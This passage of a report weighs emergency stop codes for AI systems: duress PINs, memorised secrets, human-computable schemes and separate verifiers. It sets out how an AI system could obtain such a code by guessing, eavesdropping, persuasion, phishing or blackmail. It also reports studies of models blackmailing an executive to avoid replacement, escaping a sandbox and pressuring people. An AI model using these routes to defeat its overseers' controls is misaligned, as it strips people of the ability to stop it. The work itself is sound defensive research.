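| Ordinary entries that trigger the code by mistake | False signals a year | Share of signals that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 | 47% |
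| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10 | 90% |

A duress code that is easy to remember is often close to the normal code, which also makes it easy to enter by mistake. If the two codes differ by a single digit, mistyping that digit can set off a false alarm. A longer, unrelated code would produce fewer false alarms but be harder to remember.

In the early 1990s, Wells Fargo and the police in Oakland, California, fitted "911" alarm buttons to several cash machines. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) quotes a letter in which the bank reported 500 alarms in less than six months, none of them legitimate. The police, who had asked for the buttons, then asked the bank to remove them. If 1 alarm in 100 had been real, the chance of getting 500 false ones in a row would have been less than 1%. Duress PINs should cause fewer false alarms than these buttons,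 which anyone passing by could press.

Duress codes cause false alarms that the user doesn't notice. The FTC quotes a warning that home alarm users easily confuse the duress code with the normal one. A user who makes this mistake thinks he has switched off the alarm and doesn't know that armed police may be on their way. The system hides the signal to protect real victims, so the user has no chance to correct the error.

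Police who answer hundreds of false alarms will reasonably start to assume the next one is false. Blizard's excuses would have made more sense at a monitoring station than at SOE, where the base rate of real duress was high.

A doubtful signal can still be useful if the response to it causes little disruption. An AI company could have every release order wait an hour before it takes effect. If the engineer's order contained a duress signal, the deputy would use the hour to find out whether she was safe. A false alarm would lead only to a short investigation, and the delay would not reveal the signal to the coercer because it applied to every order.

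### The FTC's study of emergency PINs

In 2009 the US Congress told the FTC to study technology that would let a customer under duress at a cash machine alert the police. Congress asked for the number and severity of crimes that such technology could prevent, its cost, and a comparison of at least three types. It named two types, an emergency PIN and an alarm button.

The FTC's staff found that no cash machine had ever used an emergency PIN, despite a popular rumor that customers could call the police by typing their PIN backwards.

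Joseph Zingher patented a reverse-PIN system in 1998, in which a customer under duress enters the PIN backwards. PINs that read the same in both directions followed a different rule, so that 2222 became 3333 and 4334 became 3443. These exceptions give a frightened customer more to remember. A competing system, ATMOnGuard, asked the customer to press one more key after the PIN to show whether the withdrawal was normal or forced. Zingher spent years trying to sell his system to banks, and banks in Kansas declined even a free trial. Illinois considered making reverse PINs compulsory, then changed its law to let ATM owners decide.

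No emergency-PIN system was in operation, so the FTC's staff couldn't compare crime before and after one was introduced. They also couldn't find out how many robberies an emergency PIN might affect. The FBI didn't count robberies of customers at cash machines because these weren't federal crimes. The Los Angeles police had a box for them on their report forms, but it didn't show whether the robber struck before or after the customer withdrew the money, and an emergency PIN is useless after the withdrawal. The staff sent questionnaires to five major banks, and the three that replied lacked the data too.

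The cost estimates were no firmer. Zingher estimated $25 a machine, or about $10 million for the country's 400,000 machines, apparently excluding license fees and maintenance. An Illinois state agency estimated at least $7.5 million, before programming costs, for only the machines it regulated in the state. A bank's machines would also have to recognize duress PINs from other banks' customers and pass the alarm to the right police force, but many emergency call centers accepted only voice calls.

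The available figures suggested a very low base rate. Surveys of banks found between one crime per million transactions and one per 3.5 million, including crimes other than robbery. Even at one per million, with the same 90% of victims signaling and 1 mistaken signal per 1,000 transactions, only about 1 signal in 1,100 would be real.

The banks that replied to the FTC had never installed an emergency PIN and saw little reason to. Bank of America and Wells Fargo feared that a robber might hurt a customer who seemed to be stalling while struggling to remember a second code. The FTC's staff found no evidence that confirmed or disproved this danger. Wells Fargo advised customers to do as the robber said, since they weren't liable for unauthorized withdrawals. The only company the staff found selling alarm buttons for cash machines told customers not to press them until the robber had left.

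A customer who did send the signal might still wait too long for help. In 2006, police arrived within five minutes in 26% of reported robberies and in six to ten minutes in another 39%, according to the Justice Department. A robber at a cash machine rarely needs to stay that long. Emergency PINs looked more promising against "express kidnappings", in which criminals drive a victim from one machine to another, because the police would have more time and each withdrawal would reveal a new location.

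The staff concluded that the costs might exceed the benefits, but that the evidence was too anecdotal to be sure. Even a working system might have changed the timing of robberies more than their number, because robbers could avoid the emergency PIN by waiting until the customer had withdrawn the money.

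## What a person can memorize and compute

A short, familiar code would be easier for a frightened bank customer to remember, but also easier for a thief to guess. Security engineers use bits to measure how hard a secret is to guess. A secret has *k* bits if an attacker has to choose among 2ᵏ equally likely possibilities, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities, or about 13.3 bits. The table compares it with two longer codes against online guessing with ten tries and offline guessing by a thief who tests a trillion codes a second.

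| Random secret | Possibilities | Chance that ten online guesses succeed | Time to try every code offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 billionths of a second |
| 20-bit code | about 1 million | about 1 in 105,000 | 1 millionth of a second |
| 56-bit code | about 72 quadrillion | about 1 in 7 quadrillion | 20 hours |

Twenty random bits are plenty if the verifier stops after ten tries. Once a thief has the stored record, even 56 bits last only 20 hours. *Towards reliable storage of 56-bit secrets in human memory* (Bonneau and Schechter, 2014) recommends key stretching, which means making each code deliberately slow to check. If a check takes an ordinary processor 2 milliseconds, the thief's work grows by about 14 bits, and the 20 hours become 37 years. Key stretching can't protect a four-digit PIN in this way. Even if a check takes an ordinary processor 2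 seconds, which adds about 24 bits, the thief can try every PIN in less than a fifth of a second.

### The codes people choose

All these figures assume a random code, but most people who choose their own code don't choose it at random. Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson (2012) estimated how much this helps a thief in *A birthday present every eleven wallets?* They had no list of real bank PINs, so they analyzed about 204,000 iPhone unlock codes and asked more than 1,100 bank customers how they had chosen their PINs, without asking for the PINs themselves.

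A thief with a stolen card can typically try six PINs, three at a cash machine and three on a handheld card reader. Six guesses have a 0.06% chance of including a random PIN. Bonneau and colleagues estimated that the chance is 1.9% for a real customer's PIN, or 8.2% if the thief knows the customer's birth date. Nearly everyone they asked carried a document showing that date in the same wallet or purse as their card. Six guesses would match 12.4% of the iPhone codes.

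Almost two-thirds of the customers said their PIN was random or came from some unrelated number, and many had kept the one their bank assigned. The average bank PIN is therefore quite hard to guess. But a thief with six tries will try the popular codes first, such as 1234 and recent years. Against him, the customers' PINs are only as hard to guess as a random 8.3-bit secret, or a 6.2-bit one if he knows the customer's birth date.

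Codes from data breaches seem easier to guess. Journalists at Australia's ABC News analyzed 29 million of them, according to TidBITS's *Is Your PIN Easy to Guess?* (2025). About 1 person in 10 used the same four-digit code, and FlowingData's *Using the same four digit PIN as others* (2025) reports that five guesses would succeed one time in eight.

Longer codes don't help much when people choose their own. Markert, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed*, had 1,220 people create phone PINs of four or six digits. Against an attacker with up to 100 guesses, the six-digit PINs were little or no safer than the four-digit ones, and for the first 40 guesses they were easier to find.

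Banning popular codes doesn't always make PINs much harder to guess. Bonneau and colleagues calculated that a list of 100 forbidden PINs would cut a thief's chance from 1.9% to 0.2%, assuming that people whose first choice was banned would spread out over the remaining PINs. But when Markert and colleagues watched people choose again, Apple's list of 274 discouraged four-digit PINs gave almost no protection, probably because people moved from one obvious code to another. The list had to cover about a tenth of all PINs to make a noticeable difference, and a list that long annoyed people.

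An emergency code should therefore come from dice or a random number generator. If no human chose the code, password-guessing software, including AI models trained on leaked passwords, can't use patterns in human choices to guess it. The holder then has to memorize a code that means nothing to her.

### Learning 56 random bits

Juels and Wong (2014), in *The Interplay of Neuroscience and Cryptography*, write that most people find it hard to remember a password with more than 20 bits of randomness. Bonneau and Schechter suspected that this was because people usually get only one brief chance to memorize a password. They tried spaced repetition, in which a person reviews the same material at intervals.

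People recruited online for what looked like a study of attention were paid about $20 to log in 90 times within 15 days and play a one-minute game each time. After entering their own password, they also had to type a "security code" that the website showed them. Some received 12 random letters and others six random words from a list of 676. Either way, the full code had 56.4 bits of entropy.

The website taught the code in three parts, each of four letters or two words. With each login it waited a third of a second longer before showing the current part, up to ten seconds, so participants could save time by typing it from memory. After a participant had typed one part from memory three times in a row, the website added the next.

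In Bonneau and Schechter's study, 126 of the 133 people who finished the task with a code to learn typed all of it from memory, typically after 36 logins. Typing the code and waiting for hints added a median of just under 12 minutes over the whole study. When asked to recall the code without help at least three days after their last login, 98 of the 112 who replied (88%) got it exactly right. People given words did slightly better than people given letters, but the difference could have been chance.

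About a fifth of the participants admitted to storing the code somewhere. They recalled it no better than the others, so cheating probably doesn't explain the result. But the success rate leaves out people who gave up. Twenty-one people with a code to learn quit after two or three games, while nobody in the comparison group, which had no code, quit that early. Four others pretended they hadn't learned the second part to avoid learning a third.

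### Codes that people rarely use

Bonneau and Schechter wrote to the same people again about two weeks later. By then only 61 of 104 (59%) could recall the whole code. Most of the rest remembered some of it, but very few came within a typing error or two, so a verifier that tolerated small mistakes would have accepted hardly any of them. In *Testing Computer-Aided Mnemonics and Feedback for Fast Memorization of High-Value Secrets*, Das, Hong and Schechter (2016) tried several memory aids to reduce this forgetting. They found that linking the words to a memorized list of pegs made little difference, and neither did giving instant feedback during practice.

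Over longer periods, people forget even passwords they chose themselves. Bonneau and Schechter cite a 1990 experiment by Zviran and Haga in which fewer than half the participants could recall a password after three months, whether they had chosen it or received a random one. Among the bank customers, 16% had forgotten a PIN at some point.

An emergency code for an AI system might go unused for years. If five engineers know it and each has a 59% chance of recalling it, there is about a 99% chance that at least one can, assuming they forget independently. But then any of the five can leak it. If the system instead requires any three of the five to enter separate codes, the chance that enough of them remember falls to 67%.

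Regular drills are a better answer. Bonneau and Schechter describe a later experiment in which people used pictures and stories to remember secrets, with about ten rehearsals over as long as 64 days. But each rehearsal on a networked computer gives someone a chance to record the code. The engineer could practice on an offline device or in her head, though in her head she might rehearse a mistake.

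None of these participants were frightened. Bonneau and Schechter's follow-up paid a dollar, and a wrong answer had no consequences, so 59% is probably too high for someone under threat. Jon Callas's warning about mistakes under real duress is an engineer's judgment rather than a measurement, but his point about lack of practice is plausible. The German operator who answered "HH" to Leo Marks's "HH" suggests that people can give a well-drilled response without thinking. Bonneau and Schechter cite an estimate that people can do this with a password if they type it at least once a day, so an engineer who drills her stop code twice a year will have to think about it in an emergency.

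### How answers use up a secret

Challenge-response can stop a simple replay, but each answer still reveals something about the secret.

Suppose the secret has *k* bits and the holder answers each question yes or no. An eavesdropper who knows the rules can eliminate every secret that would have given a different answer. Each answer gives him at most one bit on average, equivalent to halving the list of candidates. He starts with 2ᵏ candidates, so about *k* answers can leave him with only one. He could identify a 56-bit secret after 56 answers. If each answer is a decimal digit, it can reveal up to 3.3 bits, so 17 answers may be enough.

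No choice of questions avoids this limit, so the holder's only protection is to make it impractically slow to work out the secret from the answers. A hash function does this for a device, but nobody can calculate one in their head, so cryptographers have looked for calculations that a person can do mentally but a computer can't feasibly reverse.

### Sums with deliberate mistakes

*Secure Human Identification Protocols* (Hopper and Blum, 2001) proposed one of the best-known schemes. The holder memorizes certain positions in a row of digits. The verifier displays a random row of zeros and ones, and the holder counts the ones in her secret positions. She answers 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd.

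A small version with four positions has 16 possible secrets. Suppose the holder's secret is positions 1 and 3, and an eavesdropper watches four rounds.

| Challenge | Digits in positions 1 and 3 | Answer | Secrets still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1, 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 0110 | 0, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0011 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1011 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two challenges differ only in position 1 but have different answers, so position 1 must be in the secret. Position 1 alone accounts for the answer to 1100, which rules out position 2. The answer to 0110 must then come from position 3, and the answer to 0011 rules out position 4. After four answers, the eavesdropper has the whole secret. A computer can solve a much longer row the same way, using a standard method called Gaussian elimination.

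In Hopper and Blum's defense, the holder gives some wrong answers on purpose. Suppose she answers 0 to the challenge 0110 instead of 1. The same reasoning now leads the eavesdropper to positions 1 and 4. If he tries to log in and the verifier shows 0010, he answers 0, but the correct answer is 1. The verifier knows the secret and can tolerate a few mistakes, for example by accepting anyone who gets six answers out of seven right.

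Errors hide little information, but they spoil the eavesdropper's method. If one answer in seven is wrong, each answer can still reveal about 0.4 bits, so he needs roughly two and a half times as many answers as he would without errors. To solve a row of 200 positions, though, he needs about 200 correct answers, and he can't tell which answers are wrong. The chance that 200 answers contain no mistake is about 1 in 25 trillion.

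Hopper and Blum tested the scheme on a drinks machine in their department's lounge, which gave a free Coke to anyone who passed. The holder used 15 of the challenge's 200 positions, and each login took seven rounds. In one week 54 people made 195 attempts and passed 155 times, taking an average of 166 seconds. Some of the failures may have come from the design, because a person who errs at random one time in seven will make at least two mistakes in seven rounds about a quarter of the time.

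The version that people managed was also weak. Since only 15 positions matter, an attacker can search for half of them at a time and match up the halves. By Hopper and Blum's formula, this takes about 55 trillion steps, which a machine doing a trillion steps a second would finish in about a minute. They calculated that using a row of 1,000 digits with 19 secret positions would increase this to about 2⁷⁸ steps, or more than 9,000 years on the same machine. But the holder would have to find her 19 positions among 1,000 digits in every round.

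An attacker who can choose the challenges doesn't need the long search. He shows the holder the same row several times, takes her most frequent answer as the true one, and solves the puzzle as if she had made no errors. An AI system that controls her screen could do this. Hopper and Blum designed a second protocol in which the holder checks that each challenge is genuine before answering. She would need at least 576 additions to cut an impostor's chance of success to one in a million, which Hopper and Blum accepted was impractical.

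The idea has proved more useful for machines. *Authenticating Pervasive Devices with Human Protocols* adapts it for RFID tags, the cheap radio labels on goods, and adds protection against an attacker who sends his own questions to the tag.

### A digit for every picture

In *Towards Human Computable Passwords* (2014), Blocki, Blum and colleagues tried to design a scheme that doesn't require the holder to make deliberate mistakes. The holder memorizes a random digit for each of, say, 50 pictures. A challenge shows 14 of the pictures, numbered 0 to 13, and she works out one digit as follows.

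1. She adds the digits for pictures 10 and 11 and drops any tens. If they are 7 and 6, she gets 3.
2. She finds picture 3 and recalls its digit, perhaps 5.
3. She adds the digits for pictures 12 and 13, perhaps 8 and 4, and again drops the tens. The answer is 7.

An eavesdropper sees all 14 pictures and the answer, but he doesn't know which of the first ten pictures she used. Simple algebra can't recover the secret digits, because those digits determine which ones are added. Blocki and colleagues gave a puzzle-solving program 1,000 answers from a 50-picture secret, and it couldn't recover the digits. They also proved that a broad class of attacks needs many answers.

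Their overall claim of security still depends on an unproven conjecture, and one program's failure is weak evidence about what a better one could do. The leakage limit applies here too. Blocki and colleagues note that for an attacker with unlimited computing power, the number of answers needed would grow only in proportion to the number of pictures.

Memorizing fifty random digits is a heavy burden, since they come to 166 bits, about three times what Bonneau and Schechter's participants learned. Blocki and colleagues think a motivated person could learn the scheme and its secrets in a few hours. After some practice, Blocki could do a calculation of nine small steps in 7.5 seconds, but he helped design the scheme and is not a typical user.

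### Secrets that the holder can't describe

A person could reveal any of these secrets under threat. *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues, 2012) presents a scheme designed to give people a secret they can use but not reveal. The scheme relies on implicit learning, which lets people ride a bicycle without being able to explain how.

The holder plays a computer game in which circles fall down six columns, and she presses the matching key as each one reaches the bottom. Most of the circles follow a repeating hidden sequence of 30 key presses, and the rest disguise it. The game speeds up as she improves, so that she always misses about three in ten. After 30 to 45 minutes and 3,780 circles, she has become slightly better at the hidden sequence than at others.

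There are about 248 billion possible sequences, or about 38 bits. Each sequence contains every pair of different keys exactly once, so no key or pair stands out by appearing more often than the others.

To log in, the holder plays for another five or six minutes. The game mixes her sequence with two random ones, and the verifier accepts her if she does clearly better on her own sequence. Right after training, people hit 79% of the circles in their own sequence and 71% in the others. The difference is reliable for a group but often too small to identify one person.

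| Time since training | People whose own sequence stood out |
|---|---|
| None | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| One week | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| Two weeks, with a test twice as long | 49 of 80 (61%) |

Participants barely recognized their own sequence when they saw it again, rating it 6.5 out of 10 for familiarity, compared with 5.15 for unfamiliar sequences. Bojinov and colleagues also tried to extract the secret by testing participants on every possible run of three keys. Participants did no better on runs from their own sequence, so an attacker couldn't have used this method to reconstruct it.

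The protection is weaker than 38 bits, though, because an impostor can pass without knowing the sequence. If he deliberately plays badly on two of the three sequences, he has a one in three chance of doing best on the right one. Bojinov and colleagues suggest teaching the holder four sequences and hiding them among eight random ones, which lowers the impostor's chance to about 1 in 500, still only 9 bits. Someone who records several successful logins can also reconstruct the sequence, as with an ordinary password.

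Bojinov and colleagues acknowledge that a coercer can still force the holder to play. He could make her log in to a distant server and then take over the session, so they intend the game only for places such as a guarded entrance, where she has to appear in person. A coercer holding her family could still send her in alone. The scheme does stop some simpler attacks. One commenter in the online discussion *Using procedural memory to thwart "rubber-hose cryptanalysis"* points out that nobody can phone the holder and trick her into revealing a password she can't put into words.

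Bojinov and colleagues suggest watching the holder for signs of stress, such as changes in her voice or skin. *Chill-Pass* bases the check itself on such signals. The holder listens to a minute of music that gives her chills while sensors record her heart rate and brain waves, and the system compares the readings with earlier ones. In a preliminary trial with five students, it identified people with more than 90% accuracy. *Chill-Pass* predicts that fear would distort the readings so much that a coerced holder would fail. But an engineer rushing to stop a system that is deleting her company's files would be frightened too, and the check could lock her out.

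## How an AI system could predict, observe or obtain the secret

An AI system could obtain a memorized secret by guessing it, capturing it as it passes through a computer, talking the holder into revealing it, threatening the holder, or stealing a stored copy. A secret that resists one method may offer no protection against another. For example, a random 56-bit code is very hard to guess but easy to read if it appears in a chat log.

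### Guessing passwords from personal data

Passwords that people choose follow some of the patterns that language models learn from ordinary text. PassGPT, an earlier password-guessing program, learned only from leaked passwords. *PassGPT+* (2026) instead took a model already trained on general language and trained it further on passwords, and the resulting model guessed significantly better.

Personal information also makes passwords easier to guess. Zou, An and Wang (2025), in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, adapted models such as Mistral and Llama 2 to guess passwords and tested them on 11 sets of real passwords. With personal information about each user, their system found the passwords of 12.5% to 31.6% of ordinary users within 100 guesses. Even under NIST's limit of 100 failed attempts, which stops most guessing at random codes, such a system could therefore find almost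 a third of the codes people choose themselves.

Models without this training can do much worse. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) gave three models invented profiles containing names, birth dates and hobbies, and the models guessed fewer than 1.5% of the passwords. They were tiny even by 2025 standards, so the result is weak evidence of what a leading model could do.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that a model could also gather the personal information itself, for instance from social media, and use it to guess the answers to security questions. The paper doesn't measure how often this would work. An assistant that manages the engineer's mail and calendar would already have her birthday, her children's names and her travel plans.

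None of this information helps a model guess a code that the engineer picked with dice, however capable the model is. "Copper lantern" is less safe because she and her deputy made it up. A model that has learned how people invent phrases would probably try a pleasant adjective with an old-fashioned object long before it tried a random pair such as "invoice penguin".

### Imitating one person's answers

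The deputy's private question, what he and the engineer argued about on the train, requires a different kind of guess because an impostor has to answer as the engineer would. Researchers study a related ability with "digital twins", language models that use a person's past answers to predict that person's answers to new questions.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared people with their digital twins in 19 studies whose measures they had fixed in advance. The studies covered 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news article and the likelihood of applying for a job. The researchers scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. They also measured correlation, which shows how well the twins reproduce differences between people.

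| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and religion | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the accuracy came from knowing how people in general answer. Hundreds of personal answers barely increased accuracy, although they improved the weak correlation.

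Other methods do better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes interview-based agents that predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey, a US opinion survey, 83% as accurately as those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Agents that had only demographic facts reached 74%. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), selecting the past answers relevant to each new question raised a small model's rate of exact matches from 57% to 62% in one test and from 56% to 63% in another. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that on personality questionnaires, most models still stayed close to the average person.

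Opinions and preferences make poor secrets even if models predict them badly, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier test in which digital twins predicted people's answers with 72% accuracy. That was 88% of people's accuracy in repeating their own answers, which was therefore about 82%. If these figures were the chances of matching a single answer, the real engineer would get five questions in a row right only 37% of the time, and her imitator would succeed 19% of the time.

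A shared event, such as an argument on a train, is a better subject for the secret because the engineer can only answer from memory, and a model can't work out what the argument was about from her personality.

### Codes that a machine can see or hear

A random code loses its advantage once an AI system can observe part of it. Zou, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character*, studied guessers with a few clues, such as the worn keys on a door keypad. Knowing which digits were in a four-digit PIN, but not their order, raised the chance of finding it within ten guesses from 14% to 35%.

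People had chosen those PINs, but a random PIN is no safer in this situation. Four different digits have only 24 possible orders, so ten guesses will find the right one 42% of the time. If the digits were unknown, the chance would be 0.1%.

Longer passwords can also be guessed. Given personal information about the user, the password's length and one of its characters, a guesser succeeded within ten guesses 7% to 29% of the time. If it also had another of the user's passwords, it succeeded 33% to 73% of the time. Zou, Wang and Duan also recorded typing on 11 popular keyboards and found that their model made existing methods of inferring passwords from sound up to 167% more successful. An assistant that transcribes the engineer's meetings may therefore pick up keystroke sounds that help it infer her password when she logs in during a call.

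Codes sent in messages are even easier to obtain. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated AI research agent that read its team's Slack channels and private messages and learned that the project leader had restricted its right to post. The agent had access to these messages as part of its job. If the engineer sent "copper lantern" to her deputy over the company's chat system, an agent with similar access could read it.

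An AI system that has seen a secret may also reveal it in other writing. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tests this by giving a model a secret word such as "umbrella" or "copper", telling it not to reveal the word, and asking for a story, joke or essay. A second model tries to identify the word from the text. The stories leaked information about the word, so developers can't rely on telling a model to keep a code out of its output.

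One-time phrases and signatures that cover a fresh challenge limit the damage if an AI system observes them. An engineer who uses a fixed phrase should say it only in person, well away from any computer or phone that might pick it up.

### What a model can learn from training data

A company might keep its code secret but publish a description of its emergency procedure. Future models may then learn the procedure during training, before anyone connects them to the company's systems.

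In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied how to stop models from attempting blackmail in a scenario that the company had published. Models trained later could have learned about the scenario, so the researchers mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training came before publication. In the same project, they taught models the contents of Claude's constitution by training them on generated documents, which taught the facts better than chat conversations containing the same information.

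Reading about the office alarm's reversed code doesn't give a model the employee's digits, 2-3-5-9, and the alarm company can replace them if they leak. But if the engineer's duress signal is a question about Thursday's lunch, a written description of it gives away the whole secret. She would then have to agree on another signal and keep it out of the updated manual.

### Talking the holder into helping

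Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

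The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned, practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

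In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

The donation experiment shows that AI can outperform experienced professionals at getting strangers to act after a text conversation of about ten minutes. We can't use it to estimate how often an AI system would obtain a code, because giving a few pence to a well-known charity costs the donor little and breaks no rule, while an engineer who reveals an emergency code knows that she is breaking one and could lose her job.

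Persuasion also wears off, but this matters less for codes than for politics. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The engineer only has to stay persuaded long enough to type the code, and changing their mind later won't make it secret again.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots and found that those designed to extract personal details could get people to reveal them. Such details could help a model guess a password that someone chose or answer a private question.

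Passwords may be harder to extract. *Power of Words* (2025) describes a chatbot that offered to organize a participant's project files if he provided his work login. He refused because company policy prohibited sharing it, and the chatbot dropped the request. This is only one conversation, but the policy let him refuse without judging whether the offer was honest. People may be bad at judging honesty. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

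An AI system can also pretend to be someone the holder trusts. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a university, in which AI-written phishing emails that appeared to come from inside the university worked as well as emails written by communications professionals. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that people were less suspicious of AI-written emails that seemed more personal, but it measured their opinions of the emails, not whether they would give away a password.

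An engineer can't type a signing key into a fake website if the key never leaves its protected hardware. But an AI system could still persuade her to sign a harmful order without learning the key.

Lynch and colleagues give an example of a model acting through a person in this way. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 found that its company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its email to outside auditors. The model then gave evidence to a hesitant junior employee, described how she could contact outsiders, and drafted the message she posted. Another AI played the employee, so the simulation shows what the model might try, but not whether a real person would agree.

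### Blackmail

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025) tested whether models would threaten someone. Sixteen models from several developers managed email at a simulated company. In the main scenario, a model had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. It read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and was going to replace the model that afternoon.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick didn't attempt blackmail with the original prompt. Direct instructions, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, lowered Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%.

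Anthropic designed the situation to leave the models few alternatives. The emails implied that honest arguments had already failed and that nobody available could overrule the executive. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model attempted blackmail. The high rates therefore aren't estimates of how often models would blackmail someone in ordinary work.

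The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the situation was real, the model attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior.

Newer models do much better on this test. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behavior in similar situations cut its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, but that examples that also explained the reasons for behaving well cut it to about 3%.

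A score of zero on a blackmail test doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely attempted blackmail after training on similar scenarios, but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%.

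Lynch and colleagues also mention a real case in which an AI agent tried to pressure someone. The agent, running on OpenClaw, software that gives AI agents broad permissions, submitted code to the programming library matplotlib. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision.

In Anthropic's experiment, models threatened an executive to try to stop their replacement, and a similar threat could be used to demand a code. No real person received the threats, so the experiment can't show whether people would give in. The person threatened could respond with a duress signal, provided that the AI system couldn't read the messages that followed. A system that handled the company's email might see that person asking security for help. It could also keep making threats for as long as it had the damaging information, so a delay long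 enough to defeat a mugger at a cash machine wouldn't be enough.

### Stealing stored credentials

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with the help of login credentials that other organizations had left exposed.

A memorized code is safer from this kind of theft only if nobody has stored a readable copy. The engineer may have kept it out of her files, but the verifier needs some record to check it against. Hashing that record protects a long random code but not a phrase that a person chose. A verifier that checks digital signatures doesn't store a secret that could be stolen.

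### Secrets that survive each method

Any code the engineer can repeat is unsafe once she decides to reveal it. The video-game scheme is only a partial exception, because someone could still persuade or force her to play.

Splitting control among several people helps more. If five engineers all know the same code and each has a 5% chance of giving in, there is about a 23% chance that at least one reveals it. If each holds a different code and an order needs three of them, the chance that enough engineers give in falls to about 0.1%. Both figures assume that the engineers decide independently, which may not be true because an AI system could try the same successful argument on all five.

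In the table, "fails" under persuasion or pressure means that the secret gives no protection once its holder gives in.

| Type of secret | Prediction | Observation | Persuasion | Pressure | Theft of stored records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code or phrase chosen by the holder | Often fails | Fails after one use | Fails | Fails | Usually fails, even if hashed |
| Random memorized code | Survives if the verifier limits guesses | Fails after one use | Fails | Fails | Survives if long and slow to check |
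| Private question about a shared event | Survives if the answer is unusual | Survives if nobody reuses the question | Fails | Fails | Survives if no record of the answer exists |
| List of random one-time phrases | Survives | Unused phrases survive | Fails | Fails | Fails if the list is readable |
| Mental calculation with random secret digits | Survives | Survives a limited number of answers | Fails | Fails | Fails if the thief can read the digits |
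| Signing key in protected hardware | Survives | Survives if each order has a fresh challenge | Holder may sign a harmful order | Holder may sign under threat | Survives, because the verifier has only the public key |

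## Whether the model itself or a separate system should check the code

An engineer who has kept the code phrase "copper lantern" out of every file still has to give it to a verifier. The verifier can be the AI model, which reads the phrase in a message and decides how to respond, or a separate program, which checks the phrase and then changes what the model is able to do. The separate program is nearly always safer, because a model can repeat the phrase, misjudge who sent it, or accept something else in its place.

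### When the code arrives as text

A language model receives its standing instructions, the engineer's messages, web pages and output from software tools as a single stream of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Labels in the stream mark where each part came from, but secrets have no separate channel. If the engineer types "copper lantern" and an impostor later pastes it from a leaked email, the model receives the same tokens both times.

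The model can recognize the phrase only if it has the phrase in its prompt or learned it in training. A developer can change a phrase in the prompt within minutes, but users may extract it. A thief can't simply read a phrase learned in training from a file, but changing it requires retraining the model, and every copy of the model responds to the same phrase. Either way, the phrase is a shared secret. Once the engineer has typed it, it stays in the conversation, and the model may repeat it in a summary or pass it to another agent.

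A model is also bad at limiting guesses. It usually starts each conversation without any record of the others, so someone who tries one phrase in each of 1,000 conversations looks like 1,000 people who each made a single mistake.

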